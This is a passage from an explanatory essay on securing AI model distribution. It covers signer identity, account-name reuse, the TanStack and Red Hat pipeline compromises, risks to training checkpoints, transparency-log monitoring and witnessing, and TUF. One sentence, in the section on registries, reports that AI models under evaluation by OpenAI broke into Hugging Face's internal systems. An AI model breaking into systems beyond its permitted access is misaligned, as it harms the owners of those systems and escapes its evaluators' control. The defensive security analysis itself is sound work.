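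Hugging Face let only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the real account. That protection worked, but it did not apply to the second account, EleuterAI. If Huynh and Hardouin had signed their model, the signature would have been genuine and correctly identified the signer as EleuterAI. They thought this kind of impersonation was easy to defend against because it relies on a user's mistake.

A case from May 2026 suggests that it isn't easy for a verifier to know whose key signed a model. OpenAI had just released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) gives the genuine address as openai/privacy-filter and the fake one as Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the fake repository copied OpenAI's description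 almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that started the attack was named _verify_checksum_integrity, as if it checked a hash.

The fake repository became the top trending one on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns. The real number of victims is therefore unknown. But a user who compared download counts to find the genuine repository could easily have picked the wrong one.

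Signing every model it makes protects Northfield from impersonation only among users who know its real account and refuse models without its signature. CoSAI argues more broadly that nobody can pass off a model as Northfield's if Northfield signs everything it makes.

A user can also enter the right name and still receive a stranger's model. On Hugging Face, a model's address is an account name followed by a model name, such as Northfield/Heron. If an organisation deletes its account, someone else can register the account name and upload a different model to the old address. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this in 2025 and named it Model Namespace Reuse.

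If Northfield deletes its account without moving Heron, requests for the model fail, so users notice. An acquisition is more dangerous. Suppose another company buys Northfield, moves Heron to its own account and then deletes Northfield's. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so users' software keeps working. If a stranger then registers the name Northfield and uploads a model called Heron, that model takes precedence over the redirect, and users' software starts loading it without interruption.

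Unit 42 tried this on two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. In Google's Vertex AI, it found models that Google still listed as verified although their authors' accounts no longer existed. It registered one of those account names and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to its own servers. When Vertex AI ran the model, Unit 42 gained access to the isolated environment where it ran. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could register, and several vulnerable models in Kaggle's catalogue. It reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI.

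Developers can protect themselves if they request a specific version of a model by its commit identifier, as Unit 42 recommends. The identifier is a hash that depends on the repository's contents, so a new owner of the name can't serve different files under the same identifier.

A registry's signature may not protect against the reuse of abandoned names. If a registry both reissues names and signs for uploaders, the new owner of "Northfield" could get valid signatures under that name, and a verifier who expected that account would accept them. The same could happen with an email address if Northfield let its web domain lapse and someone else bought it. A registry can prevent the problem for account names by never reissuing them, or by including a permanent account number in its identity tokens, as long as verifiers check the number.

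### Naming the expected signer in advance

The hospital must decide whose signature it expects before it looks at the file. If it reads the account from the signature and then checks whether that account made the signature, a lookalike account passes as easily as the real one. Sigstore's program therefore requires the user to specify the expected account and identity provider. The provider matters because an address such as release@northfield.example is only as reliable as the service that verifies it.

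A verifier should get the signer's name from a source that an attacker is unlikely to control along with the model. The model's page on the registry is the worst source, because anyone who uploads a false model also writes its page. The fake Privacy Filter page even linked to OpenAI's real documentation.

IBM publishes the expected account for its Granite models on its own website, so an attacker would also have to change that site to get users to accept a different account. The page writes the account's address in lowercase in the text but with capitals in the command, which could matter to a program that treats addresses as case-sensitive.

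A customer can also have the producer name its signing account in their contract. Without a contract or an official page, a verifier can record which account signed the first release and require the same account for later ones. This would expose an impostor who appears later. But if the first release came from an impostor, the verifier will keep trusting the impostor and may reject the real producer's releases.

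CoSAI wants each organisation to list acceptable signers in a deployment policy and to check the signer against that list before checking the model's integrity. Users find this hard. In *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) analysed about 3,900 GitHub discussions, from November 2021 to November 2025, of problems with Sigstore and four comparable systems. Policies and configuration, verification, and command-line tools were among the most frequent sources of trouble. They conclude that these systems relieve people of managing keys but move the difficulty elsewhere. They couldn't count users who skipped verification and never reported a problem.

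### Replaced, lost and ageing keys

A policy goes out of date when the signer's key or account changes. Producers may replace a key as a routine precaution, called rotation, or because they lost it or somebody stole it. A verifier who holds only the old key can't tell Northfield's new key from an impostor's. The same ambiguity appears in the code changes that Mockus examined. Of 39 million author names with signed changes, 87.5% had one key and 11.9% had two. A second key could mean either that the developer replaced the first or that somebody else was using the name.

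Northfield can connect the two keys by using the old one to sign a statement that contains the new one. This works only while Northfield alone has the old key. Northfield can't sign the statement if it has lost that key, and a thief with a copy can sign a rival statement. In either case, Northfield has to contact its verifiers some other way, such as through its website or by phone. Replacing a key is easier if Northfield has its own certificate authority, because it can certify the new key under the same root, provided the root key is safe.

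If Northfield loses its private key, verifiers can still check its existing signatures with the public key. Theft is worse, because a thief can sign a false training record and backdate it to before the theft. If Northfield tells verifiers to reject everything signed with the stolen key, they lose the genuine records too, unless a log or other independent record shows which signatures existed before the theft.

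Google (2025) recommends Sigstore partly because developers don't want to manage keys and replace them after a theft. But the accounts Sigstore relies on instead can also change, such as when the employee who signs leaves or the company changes its name. Verifiers then need a more complicated policy that accepts the new account for new releases and the old account for earlier ones.

Keys also weaken with age, even if nobody steals them. A public key for RSA, a widely used signature method, contains a large number n = p × q, where p and q are secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor n into p and q can calculate the private key. The difficulty of factoring n depends on its length.

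In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit number from the RSA challenge list, a set of test numbers for factoring. Factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work, according to the standard formula for the number field sieve, the usual method for numbers of this size.

A key's security margin shrinks as computers and software improve. NIST's signature standard requires RSA keys of at least 2048 bits, but a record signed years ago with a shorter key is only as safe as that key.

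Provenance records may have to last much longer than most software releases. A court might ask in 2040 which data went into Heron. If Northfield had signed its training record with a 1024-bit RSA key, somebody might by then be able to factor the key and sign a different record with the original date, and both records would verify. Northfield should therefore use a longer key from the start, enter the signature in an independent log that records the date, and sign the record again with a newer key before the old one becomes weak.

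According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, Sigstore signs with ECDSA by default, which relies on elliptic curves rather than factoring. Sigstore's throwaway keys also reduce the risk from someone later working out an old private key, because the matching certificate will have expired. This holds only if the record of signing times can be trusted. But Sigstore's log and certificate authority use long-lived keys.

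## What goes wrong when an automated pipeline holds the right to sign?

In many companies, a build pipeline signs releases in the producer's name without anyone logging in. A build pipeline is a series of automated jobs that turns source code into a finished product, and letting it sign is called delegated signing. Even if the hospital knows exactly which pipeline should sign Heron, that pipeline may still sign something Northfield never made.

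Most of the evidence comes from npm, GitHub's registry and the main one for JavaScript packages. During 2026, attackers repeatedly got publishers' own pipelines to release malware. These incidents involved software packages rather than model weights, but they matter for models because the pipelines signed through Sigstore with the same kind of identity token that keyless model signing uses.

### From identity token to published release

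A pipeline used to need a stored token to publish, and anyone who found that token could publish too, as with the exposed Hugging Face tokens that Lanyado collected. In July 2025 npm introduced an alternative called trusted publishing. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository may publish a package, and which workflow file (the list of steps for an automated job) it must use.
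2. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues the job a signed identity token.
3. npm accepts the token in exchange for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

The job can also use its identity token to sign an attestation of where the package came from, through keyless signing. Anyone who holds the token while it is valid can therefore publish and sign as the project.

Producers have good reasons to let a pipeline sign for them. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) lists the main ones: there are no long-lived tokens to store, replace or leak, and every release gets provenance automatically. But malicious code running inside the job can take a token and use it at once, so GitHub's claim that the credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused" turned out to be wrong in that case. The claim is roughly right about an outsider who finds an old token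 in a log file.

### What the SLSA build levels require

SLSA, the software supply-chain project, grades build platforms by how hard it is to falsify their records. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the producer built the package, which may be unsigned | Mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted platform that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
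| 3 | Everything in level 2, on a hardened platform | Tampering during the build |

Anyone can forge a level 1 record. Forging a level 2 record takes a deliberate attack, though it may be an easy one. Level 3 also prevents builds from affecting one another, even within the same project, and keeps the build steps that a developer writes from reaching the secret that signs the record.

Both protections matter because a build job runs a lot of code that the producer didn't write, including test tools and downloaded components. At level 2, all of that code may have access to the signing identity. According to SLSA's analysis of the TanStack attack, at level 2 a verifier trusts every developer who can influence the pipeline, whereas at level 3 the verifier trusts the platform.

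The hospital can't tell the level from a valid signature. The level depends on how the platform works, and attestations from a level 2 platform verify just as well as those from a level 3 platform.

### The TanStack attack of 11 May 2026

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. One of them, react-router, gets over 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Unit 42. TanStack's *Postmortem* details how an outsider with no stolen password published malware in the project's name, through steps that each depended on a decision about what to trust.

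TanStack let one of its automated jobs run strangers' code without a maintainer's approval. Anybody can propose a change to an open-source project, and this job measured how a proposal would affect the size of the libraries by running the proposed code with some of the project's own rights. On the morning of 11 May, the attacker submitted a proposal containing malicious code. The main test job waited for an approval that never came, but the measuring job ran the code.

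The developer who wrote that job had seen the danger and limited the job to read-only permissions. But the limit didn't cover the cache, a store of downloaded components that jobs reuse to save time. The release job used the same cache and trusted its contents. At 11:29 the measuring job cached components that the attacker's code had altered. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it, so a maintainer who looked at it afterwards would have seen no changes.

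The altered components stayed in the cache for almost eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix from another contributor, which started the release job. The job loaded the cache and ran the attacker's code with the right to request an identity token. The code took the token and used it to publish directly to npm.

npm, for its part, trusted any request that came with a token from the right workflow. The job's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed and the job skipped it. npm accepted the releases anyway. A second release job, which started after another merge, went the same way. Between 19:20 and 19:26 the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two of each. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the security advisory on the attack, confirms that the attacker never modified the publishing workflow.

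The releases carried valid attestations, which named TanStack's real repository, its real release workflow and its main branch. Everything in them was accurate.

An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50. TanStack had no alert of its own and admits it was partly lucky, because the malware broke the project's tests and made the attack conspicuous. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. TanStack also couldn't withdraw most of the bad versions itself, because npm doesn't let publishers remove a package that others depend on. People could still install those versions while TanStack waited for npm's security team to act.

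### How the worm spread

The malware, a worm that researchers named Mini Shai-Hulud, stole credentials from the machines that installed it and used them to publish infected versions of the victims' own packages. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had counted 373 malicious versions across 169 npm packages, plus some Python packages.

The French AI developer Mistral AI was among the victims. Mistral (2026) traced its case to one developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure. The infected packages were client libraries, which customers use to send requests to Mistral's models. The npm versions did no harm because they called a file that didn't exist. The Python version stole credentials from Linux machines that loaded it. Each set stayed online for a few hours.

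### Did the attackers defeat level 3?

Many reports claimed that the malicious packages published by the Mini Shai-Hulud worm had valid provenance. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) quotes a researcher at the security company StepSecurity, who said the packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". Unit 42 called the worm the first documented one to publish malicious npm packages with valid level 3 provenance.

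SLSA agrees that the attestations were cryptographically valid but disputes the label, because npm's built-in provenance meets only level 2. Level 3 forbids one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses, and forbids build steps from reaching the platform's signing secrets. The attack depended on both, so a platform that met level 3 would have blocked this route.

SLSA is right that a level 3 platform would have stopped a poisoned cache, but the argument is slightly circular because level 3 means, by definition, that nobody can poison a shared cache. A producer still needs to know whether it can get such a platform. According to SLSA, the current way to reach level 3 on GitHub is for developers to call a shared workflow instead of writing their own. That leaves fewer people to trust, but a verifier then depends on whoever controls the shared workflow.

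Verifiers can insist on an expected builder, meaning that they accept a package only if its attestation names the platform, repository and workflow they specified in advance. SLSA also concedes that this check would have passed in the TanStack case, because the wrong code was running inside the expected pipeline. It adds that no policy applied to the attestation afterwards can make up for this.

The same would be true of Heron. The hospital could look up Northfield's signing workflow in a contract, compare it with the certificate and find that they matched exactly, even though an attacker had made the file.

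### The Red Hat compromise of June 2026

Three weeks later, attackers published malware through the pipelines of Red Hat, the software company. This time they started with an employee's account, which a malicious code-editor extension had compromised, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026). On 29 May somebody used the account to insert malicious code into the company's repositories.

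Unit 42 reports that the attacker's changes bypassed code review. The attacker then triggered the automated jobs, which requested identity tokens and published infected packages with valid provenance. Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* reports that the releases came in two bursts on 1 June, one lasting about half a minute and the other under three minutes.

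Red Hat found 32 infected packages, all parts of the web interface for one of its services. None had gone into a released product. The company hadn't published a new version of the interface in that period, and its publication process removes scripts that run at installation. It closed the incident on 17 June.

The two attacks produced the same result, a genuine attestation on a malicious package, but they need different defences:

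| | TanStack | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got in | A proposal from an outsider | An employee's account |
| Where the malicious code entered the build | A shared cache | The company's own repositories |
| Would isolating builds have helped? | Yes, it would have blocked the cache route | No, the platform would have built the malicious code faithfully |
| Would a rule requiring code review have helped? | No, the project's own source code was clean | Yes, if somebody enforced it |

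Attackers have since used the Red Hat route again. SC Media's commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* describes how, on 4 August, an attacker gained control of the GitHub account that publishes keyv, a library with about 127 million weekly downloads. The attacker pushed malicious code to the main branch and made a release, which the pipeline signed. Within hours the worm had reached more than 1,280 packages.

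A smaller case in September involved a package that connects AI systems to outside tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports the security company CloudSEK's conclusion that "push access was publish access". The attacker could already change the main branch, and edited three lines of the workflow so that any change there would start a release. The malicious version was the latest one for about 35 minutes, and its attestation is still in Sigstore's public log.

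### The same weaknesses in model training

Suppose Northfield trains Heron for six weeks on a shared cluster. Every few hours the job saves and signs a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights. When a machine fails, the job restarts from the latest checkpoint.

The storage for those checkpoints has the same role as TanStack's cache. Somebody with write access could replace a checkpoint after a crash. If the job loads it without checking the signature, training continues from the altered weights and the job signs the next checkpoint as usual. From then on the signatures verify, and the training statement lists the correct code and job.

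Northfield can stop this by checking each checkpoint's signature before loading it. But this check doesn't help if the attacker has code running inside the training job, because that code can sign a doctored checkpoint too. The code could get in through one of the many software packages the job loads, as malware did in the release jobs.

The risk is greater in a long run because signing access stays open for longer. An npm release job needs its identity token for a few minutes. A six-week job that signs its own checkpoints needs either the ability to request new tokens throughout the run or a long-lived key. Malicious code that gets in during the first week could sign as Northfield for the remaining five weeks.

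Many people may also have legitimate access to the cluster, including researchers who adjust settings and engineers who restart failed machines. *Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025), Google's guidance on AI supply chains, notes that training often consists of ad hoc steps that aren't recorded in any central configuration. It adds that the length and cost of training make SLSA harder to apply to AI.

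SLSA level 3 forbids a build from influencing the environment of a later build. This rule fits training particularly badly, because a restarted run has to continue from the earlier run's checkpoint. SLSA allows outside influence through declared parameters, so Northfield could treat every restart as a new build and record the checkpoint's hash as one of its inputs. Changes to the learning rate or data mix halfway through a run would need the same treatment.

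Northfield would also find it harder to notice an attack. The TanStack malware broke tests, and in the Red Hat case Unit 42 saw a file grow from about 200 KB to 4.29 MB. But doctored weights can be exactly the same size as the originals and pass the same benchmarks, as the edited GPT-J-6B model nearly did. Outsiders recognised the malicious TanStack packages within about half an hour, but nobody has a comparable method for detecting a backdoor in a model.

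None of the attacks described here reached a model's weights. The comparison is based on how training jobs work, and it doesn't show how often anyone attacks them.

### Moving the signing key out of the job

A producer can have a separate service do the signing so that the pipeline job never holds the key or the identity token. Two incidents at OpenAI show why this is worth doing, although both involved certificates for its apps, not its models.

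OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes a job that helped sign the company's macOS apps. On 31 March, the job downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used library, while it had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI concluded that the malware probably hadn't taken the certificate, partly because of the timing of the job's steps, but replaced the certificate anyway.

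The TanStack worm then reached two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers took a limited set of credentials from code repositories that also contained signing certificates for several OpenAI products. The company had to replace those certificates and gave macOS users until 12 June to update their apps. It found no sign that anyone had misused a certificate in either incident.

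A separate signing service would have kept the certificates away from both the job and the repositories, but it could still sign a bad file that the job sends it. A service that rejected files from failed jobs would have blocked the TanStack malware, but only because the tests failed.

For Heron, the service should run some checks of its own. It could read the final weights from storage that the training job can no longer change, compute the hash itself, and compare the run's code and settings with a version that Northfield approved beforehand. This is compatible with CoSAI's advice to sign a model as early as possible, provided the signing happens outside the training job.

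### Demanding evidence about the source code

A build attestation identifies the source code but doesn't show whether anyone reviewed it. SLSA 1.2, the current version, adds source attestations, which record who was involved in a change to the repository, whether the branch was protected, and whether the change met the review requirements. A verifier can then require both attestations.

Reviewing changes before the pipeline signs them is the natural defence against the Red Hat attack, where nobody had reviewed the malicious changes. It could also have caught the keyv release if the project had required a second person to approve each change. But many open-source libraries have only one active maintainer, so there may be no second person to ask.

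Source attestations would not have helped against the TanStack attack, because the code in the main branch was fine. They would not reveal a doctored checkpoint either. Northfield could prove that two engineers reviewed every line of Heron's training code even if the weights came from a file neither engineer had seen.

### Asking a person to approve

Once TanStack had set up trusted publishing, nobody had to approve individual releases. Eleven days after the attack, GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced an optional approval step. The pipeline uploads a package to a waiting area, and a maintainer must approve it with a second login factor before anyone can install it. A project can limit its pipeline to staging, in which case npm rejects any attempt to publish directly.

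With that limit in place, the 84 malicious versions would have sat in the queue, and a maintainer who hadn't planned a release would probably have wondered what they were. A maintainer would be less likely to spot malware in a release that was due anyway, but npm has since reduced this risk by disabling the approval button until a malware scan has finished.

Staged publishing does not require a second person to approve a release. GitHub states in its answers to users' questions that any maintainer who may publish a package may also approve it, so an attacker who controls one maintainer's account and second factor could submit malicious code and approve its release.

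The settings can also undermine each other. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that a package can have several publishing rules and a token needs to match only one. If maintainers restrict the main pipeline to staging but forget to remove an old rule that allows direct publishing, an attacker can use the old rule.

For Heron, Northfield should require approval from someone who didn't run the training job. The approver can confirm that Northfield planned the release, that the hash matches the one the training team reported through another channel, and that the record accounts for every restart, though they can't judge the weights by looking at them. The second signature adds little if the approver signs without making these checks.

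### Delegating less

TanStack observed that any code in its release workflow could obtain a token that allowed it to publish. The obvious improvement is to build and test in one job that cannot request a token, and publish in a second job that does nothing else. Malicious code in the tests could not then obtain the token. But the second job still publishes files produced by the first, so that code could still tamper with the package.

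Unit 42 recommends a different restriction, which is to let only a specific workflow on a protected branch publish. It blames the attack on a publishing rule that trusted the whole repository. That is hard to reconcile with TanStack's account, in which the rule covered the release workflow on the main branch and the token came from that workflow on that branch. The restriction would block tokens from other workflows, but it wouldn't have stopped this attack.

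A rule that names a workflow file is also only as strict as the controls on editing that file. In the September case, the attacker rewrote the workflow. Northfield should require a second person to review any change to the files that define its signing jobs.

A rule can also fail if it identifies a repository only by name. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm recorded the name of the trusted repository but ignored GitHub's permanent number for it. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could register the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename and publish the package. The resulting signature would have been valid, as with reused account names on a model registry. Help Net Security reports that more than 1,500 packages were vulnerable to this attack.

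GitHub announced a fix on 2 October 2026. A rule now expires after 48 hours unless somebody uses it, and the first successful release ties the rule to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub's statement does not make clear whether this also covers rules that projects had already used. Nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw.

GitHub has also blocked parts of the TanStack route. In June 2026 it changed the standard tool that fetches code for a job, which now blocks the most common ways of running an outsider's proposal with a project's rights (GitHub, 2026). Developers can switch the protection off, and it doesn't cover jobs that fetch the code by other means. Eight days later, GitHub announced that jobs outsiders can start are no longer allowed to write to the main branch's cache (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026).

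The cache change is the more dependable of the two because it works even when a developer has made the original mistake. Northfield could apply the same idea to its cluster by letting experimental jobs read the official checkpoints but never write to their folder.

### Watching for releases that shouldn't exist

Both TanStack jobs that published malware ended in failure. A failed job shouldn't release anything, so SLSA suggests an alert whenever one does. But ordinary tools for verifying attestations don't check whether the job succeeded.

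SLSA estimates that such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours, which looks optimistic. Outsiders reported the attack about half an hour after the first releases, so a faster alert would have saved roughly half an hour unless the response was also automatic. The first job failed at 19:20:47, eight seconds after its malicious releases appeared, and the second batch followed at 19:26:14. An automatic block would have worked better than an alert, because if the failure had suspended the project's right to publish, npm would have rejected the second batch, about half of the 84 versions.

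The alert only catches attackers who break the tests, and anyone who has read TanStack's account now knows to leave them intact. Unit 42 reports that the worm's source code has been public since 12 May. CloudSEK recommends a second alert for any change to the conditions that start a release. In the September case, that alert could have gone off 14 minutes before the attacker finished setting up the workflow to publish automatically.

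Northfield would have to adapt the failure alert, since long training runs often crash and restart, leaving good checkpoints behind. An alert on every signature from a failed job would go off so often that staff would soon ignore it. Northfield could instead alert staff when a checkpoint from an unfinished run gets a release signature, or when the public log shows a signature under Northfield's account that doesn't match any planned release.

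## What can a registry or a public log get wrong while signatures stay valid?

An alert like that works only if the public log shows Northfield the same entries it shows everyone else, and only if Northfield reads them. The hospital similarly depends on the registry, which can provide an outdated version of Heron or hide a newer one without changing any signatures.

### How a log proves that it contains an entry

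Sigstore's main log has grown to billions of entries, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, the documentation of a software project called AICR. The hospital can't download all of them to look for Heron's. Transparency logs therefore use a Merkle tree, the same structure that Sentry uses to hash weights. For a log with eight entries, e1 to e8, the log's software computes:

- h1 = H(e1), h2 = H(e2), and so on up to h8
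- h12 = H(h1 || h2), and in the same way h34, h56 and h78
- h1234 = H(h12 || h34) and h5678 = H(h56 || h78)
- root = H(h1234 || h5678)

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed statement is a checkpoint.

Suppose the entry for Heron is e3. To prove that it is in the log, the operator supplies h4, h12 and h5678, which are the neighbouring hashes on the way from e3 up to the root. The hospital then does four calculations:

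1. It hashes e3 to get h3.
2. It combines h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. It combines h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. It combines h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint.

The hashes used to compute the root from e3 form an inclusion proof. If e3 were not in the tree, somebody would have to invent hashes that lead to the same root, which a sound hash function makes infeasible. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of about a million entries (2^20) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256 at 32 bytes each. A billion entries need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

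A consistency proof shows that nobody has rewritten earlier entries. Suppose a monitor saved the root, H(h1234 || h56), when the log had six entries. After two more entries, the operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The monitor checks that H(h1234 || h56) equals the saved root and that H(h1234 || H(h56 || h78)) equals the new one. If the operator had altered the third entry in the meantime, no value of h1234 would produce both roots. Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* says Purdue University runs a monitor that does this for Sigstore's log.

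### Who watches the log?

If a thief uses Northfield's account to sign a doctored version of Heron, the log entry still gets a valid inclusion proof. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checks on the log operator's conduct from checks on whether the entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people can easily do some of these checks and believe they have done them all. Northfield can notice the false entry because it is in the log, but Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) concludes that this benefit is "greatly reduced" if nobody monitors new entries.

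Meiklejohn and colleagues say that even without monitoring, logging assures users that they see the same version of a model as everyone else. That seems too strong. Northfield, or a thief, could sign two different files as Heron 1.0 and give one of them only to the hospital. Both entries would be in the log, but somebody would still have to spot the duplicate.

There is little evidence on how many producers monitor the log. In the interviews for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), eight participants used Sigstore's log, three of them still in a pilot phase, and participants hardly mentioned monitoring. Eight users is a small sample, and people may monitor the log without mentioning it in an interview, but the result isn't surprising because monitoring this log has been hard.

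NVIDIA's AICR team wanted to monitor the public Rekor log for any signature under its release identity that no release had produced. The log's original version, Rekor v1, has a search index, but the index doesn't cover the identity in a keyless certificate, and an automated pipeline has no email address or fixed public key to search for instead. The team would have had to read every entry that anyone submitted. When it measured such a scan, the scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew, so one day's entries would have taken about 50 days to read.

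Rekor v2 stores its entries in static files, which a monitor can fetch 256 entries at a time. NVIDIA puts the speedup at about two orders of magnitude, which would let a monitor scan the log roughly twice as fast as it grows. Sigstore released v2 in October 2025 and planned to make it the default, but now intends to keep v1 as the default "for the foreseeable future". Version 2 requires changes to client programs, and the coming move to quantum-resistant cryptography will require more, so Sigstore wants to minimize disruption to users until then. Producers can opt in to v2, as AICR did.

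Opting in still leaves a gap, because each bundle identifies the log that holds its entry, and up-to-date verification programs accept either version. If Northfield watched only v2, a thief with access to its account could submit a signature to v1, and the hospital's check would still succeed. Northfield would have to watch both logs or persuade its customers to reject v1 entries for new releases.

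Watching v1 may be easier than NVIDIA's measurement suggests. In August 2025 Sigstore announced a searchable copy of the log in BigQuery, Google's database service. Northfield could search it for its own name if it trusted the copy to be complete and up to date. For v2, Trail of Bits has prepared Sigstore's monitoring program, rekor-monitor, for production use, and anyone with a GitHub repository can run it as a ready-made job. In December 2025, a hosted service that alerts subscribers was still a next step.

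Monitoring can fail when it produces too many alerts. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes a failure in Certificate Transparency, the older logging system for web certificates. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service. Cloudflare runs certificate logs and sells alerts to its customers, yet it learned of the certificates from outsiders. It found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

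iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* quotes the company's explanation, which begins "We failed three times". Its system didn't send alerts for certificates on numerical addresses. Its filtering was too weak for the number of certificates it handles. And because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't turned them on for all its domains. Cloudflare later changed the service to leave out certificates that it had issued itself, as Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* explains. Northfield should filter out its own planned releases in the same way from the start.

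### A log with two histories

Northfield could watch the log perfectly and still miss a forgery if the log's operator shows different histories to different people. An intruder with the log's signing key could do the same. A glossary on pkg.go.dev, the documentation site for the Go programming language, calls this a split view and defines it as two views of a log where neither is an earlier stage of the other.

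For example, both histories might agree on e1 and e2 but differ at e3. The hospital sees a thief's signature on a doctored Heron there, while Northfield and Purdue see somebody else's harmless package. The operator signs a checkpoint for each history. The hospital's inclusion proof leads to a signed root, Northfield finds nothing suspicious, and Purdue's consistency checks pass because its copy of the history never changes.

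A split view only hides a forgery, so the attacker still needs a certificate in Northfield's name, from a stolen login or a compromised certificate authority. But the hospital is unlikely to notice the split, since it normally checks the proof in the bundle offline and never compares roots with anyone.

The usual defence is a witness, an independent party that countersigns checkpoints. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness remembers the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only after verifying a consistency proof between the two. An honest witness therefore can't sign both histories. Witnesses are there to make sure that Northfield can see a thief's signature in the log. They don't examine the entries, so they would still countersign a log that contains one.

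One witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, but a verifier that relies on one witness has to trust it completely. The verifier can instead require signatures from N out of M witnesses. An attacker with two histories then needs N signatures on each, so at least 2N − M witnesses must sign both, and all of those must be dishonest. If the hospital requires 3 of 5, a single dishonest witness makes the attack possible. If it requires 4 of 5, the attacker needs three dishonest witnesses, but the hospital will reject genuine new checkpoints whenever two witnesses are offline.

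This arithmetic assumes that the witnesses are independent. transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small machines built for witnessing. But one team at Google, TrustFabric, operates the network, and transparency.dev acknowledges that the system needs more independent operators.

Sigstore's log has only partly adopted witnessing. Sigstore said in *Rekor v2 GA*, from October 2025, that it would implement witnessing "soon", and it enabled the feature in the v2 software a month later. The feature still needs witnesses to work. An earlier volunteer network, OmniWitness, followed Sigstore's log among others, but the newer services are mostly unfinished. transparency.dev lists development and staging witnesses from TrustFabric, whose production witness is still in preparation. IPng Networks also has testing and staging witnesses and is building a production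 one.

The hospital's software would also have to require the extra signatures. According to *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain*, a client should accept an entry only if witnesses have countersigned the root and none of them has a different root. A producer who stays with the default log doesn't get v2's built-in witnessing. For now, the hospital is mostly trusting Sigstore's operators not to show it a different history from the one others see.

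### What a registry can do with genuine signatures

In July 2026 AI models that OpenAI (2026) was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. A dishonest registry, or an intruder in control of one, has four ways to mislead the hospital without forging anything:

- serve an old version of Heron that Northfield really did sign
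- withhold a new version
- delete the signature file, so that Heron looks merely unsigned
- keep serving a version that Northfield has withdrawn

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for securing software updates against attacks like these. TUF's *Security* defines a rollback attack as presenting files older than those the client has already seen. In an indefinite freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting files the client has already seen, so the client never learns of newer ones. Both definitions depend on what the client has already seen, and a hospital downloading Heron for the first time has no earlier version to compare it with.

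TUF adds four signed files to a repository:

1. The root file lists the keys that clients should trust. Clients receive their first copy with the software.
2. The targets file lists the available files, with the hash and size of each.
3. The snapshot file lists the current version number of every targets file.
4. The timestamp file contains the hash of the current snapshot. An automated process signs it again at frequent intervals.

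Each file has a version number and an expiry date. A client rejects a version number lower than the last one it accepted, and it rejects anything that has expired. Sigstore's programs already use TUF to obtain Sigstore's own keys, but that doesn't tell the hospital which version of Heron is current. For that, Northfield would have to publish TUF files for its models. The results would be:

| What the registry does | Ordinary signature check | Check with TUF |
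|---|---|---|
| Labels the Heron 0.9 files "1.0" | Passes | Fails, because the signed list gives other hashes for 1.0 |
| Restores everything, TUF files included, to its state before 1.0 | Passes | Fails if the hospital has seen newer TUF files, and otherwise once the old ones expire |
| Withholds Heron 1.1 | Passes | Reports a possible freeze once the TUF files expire |
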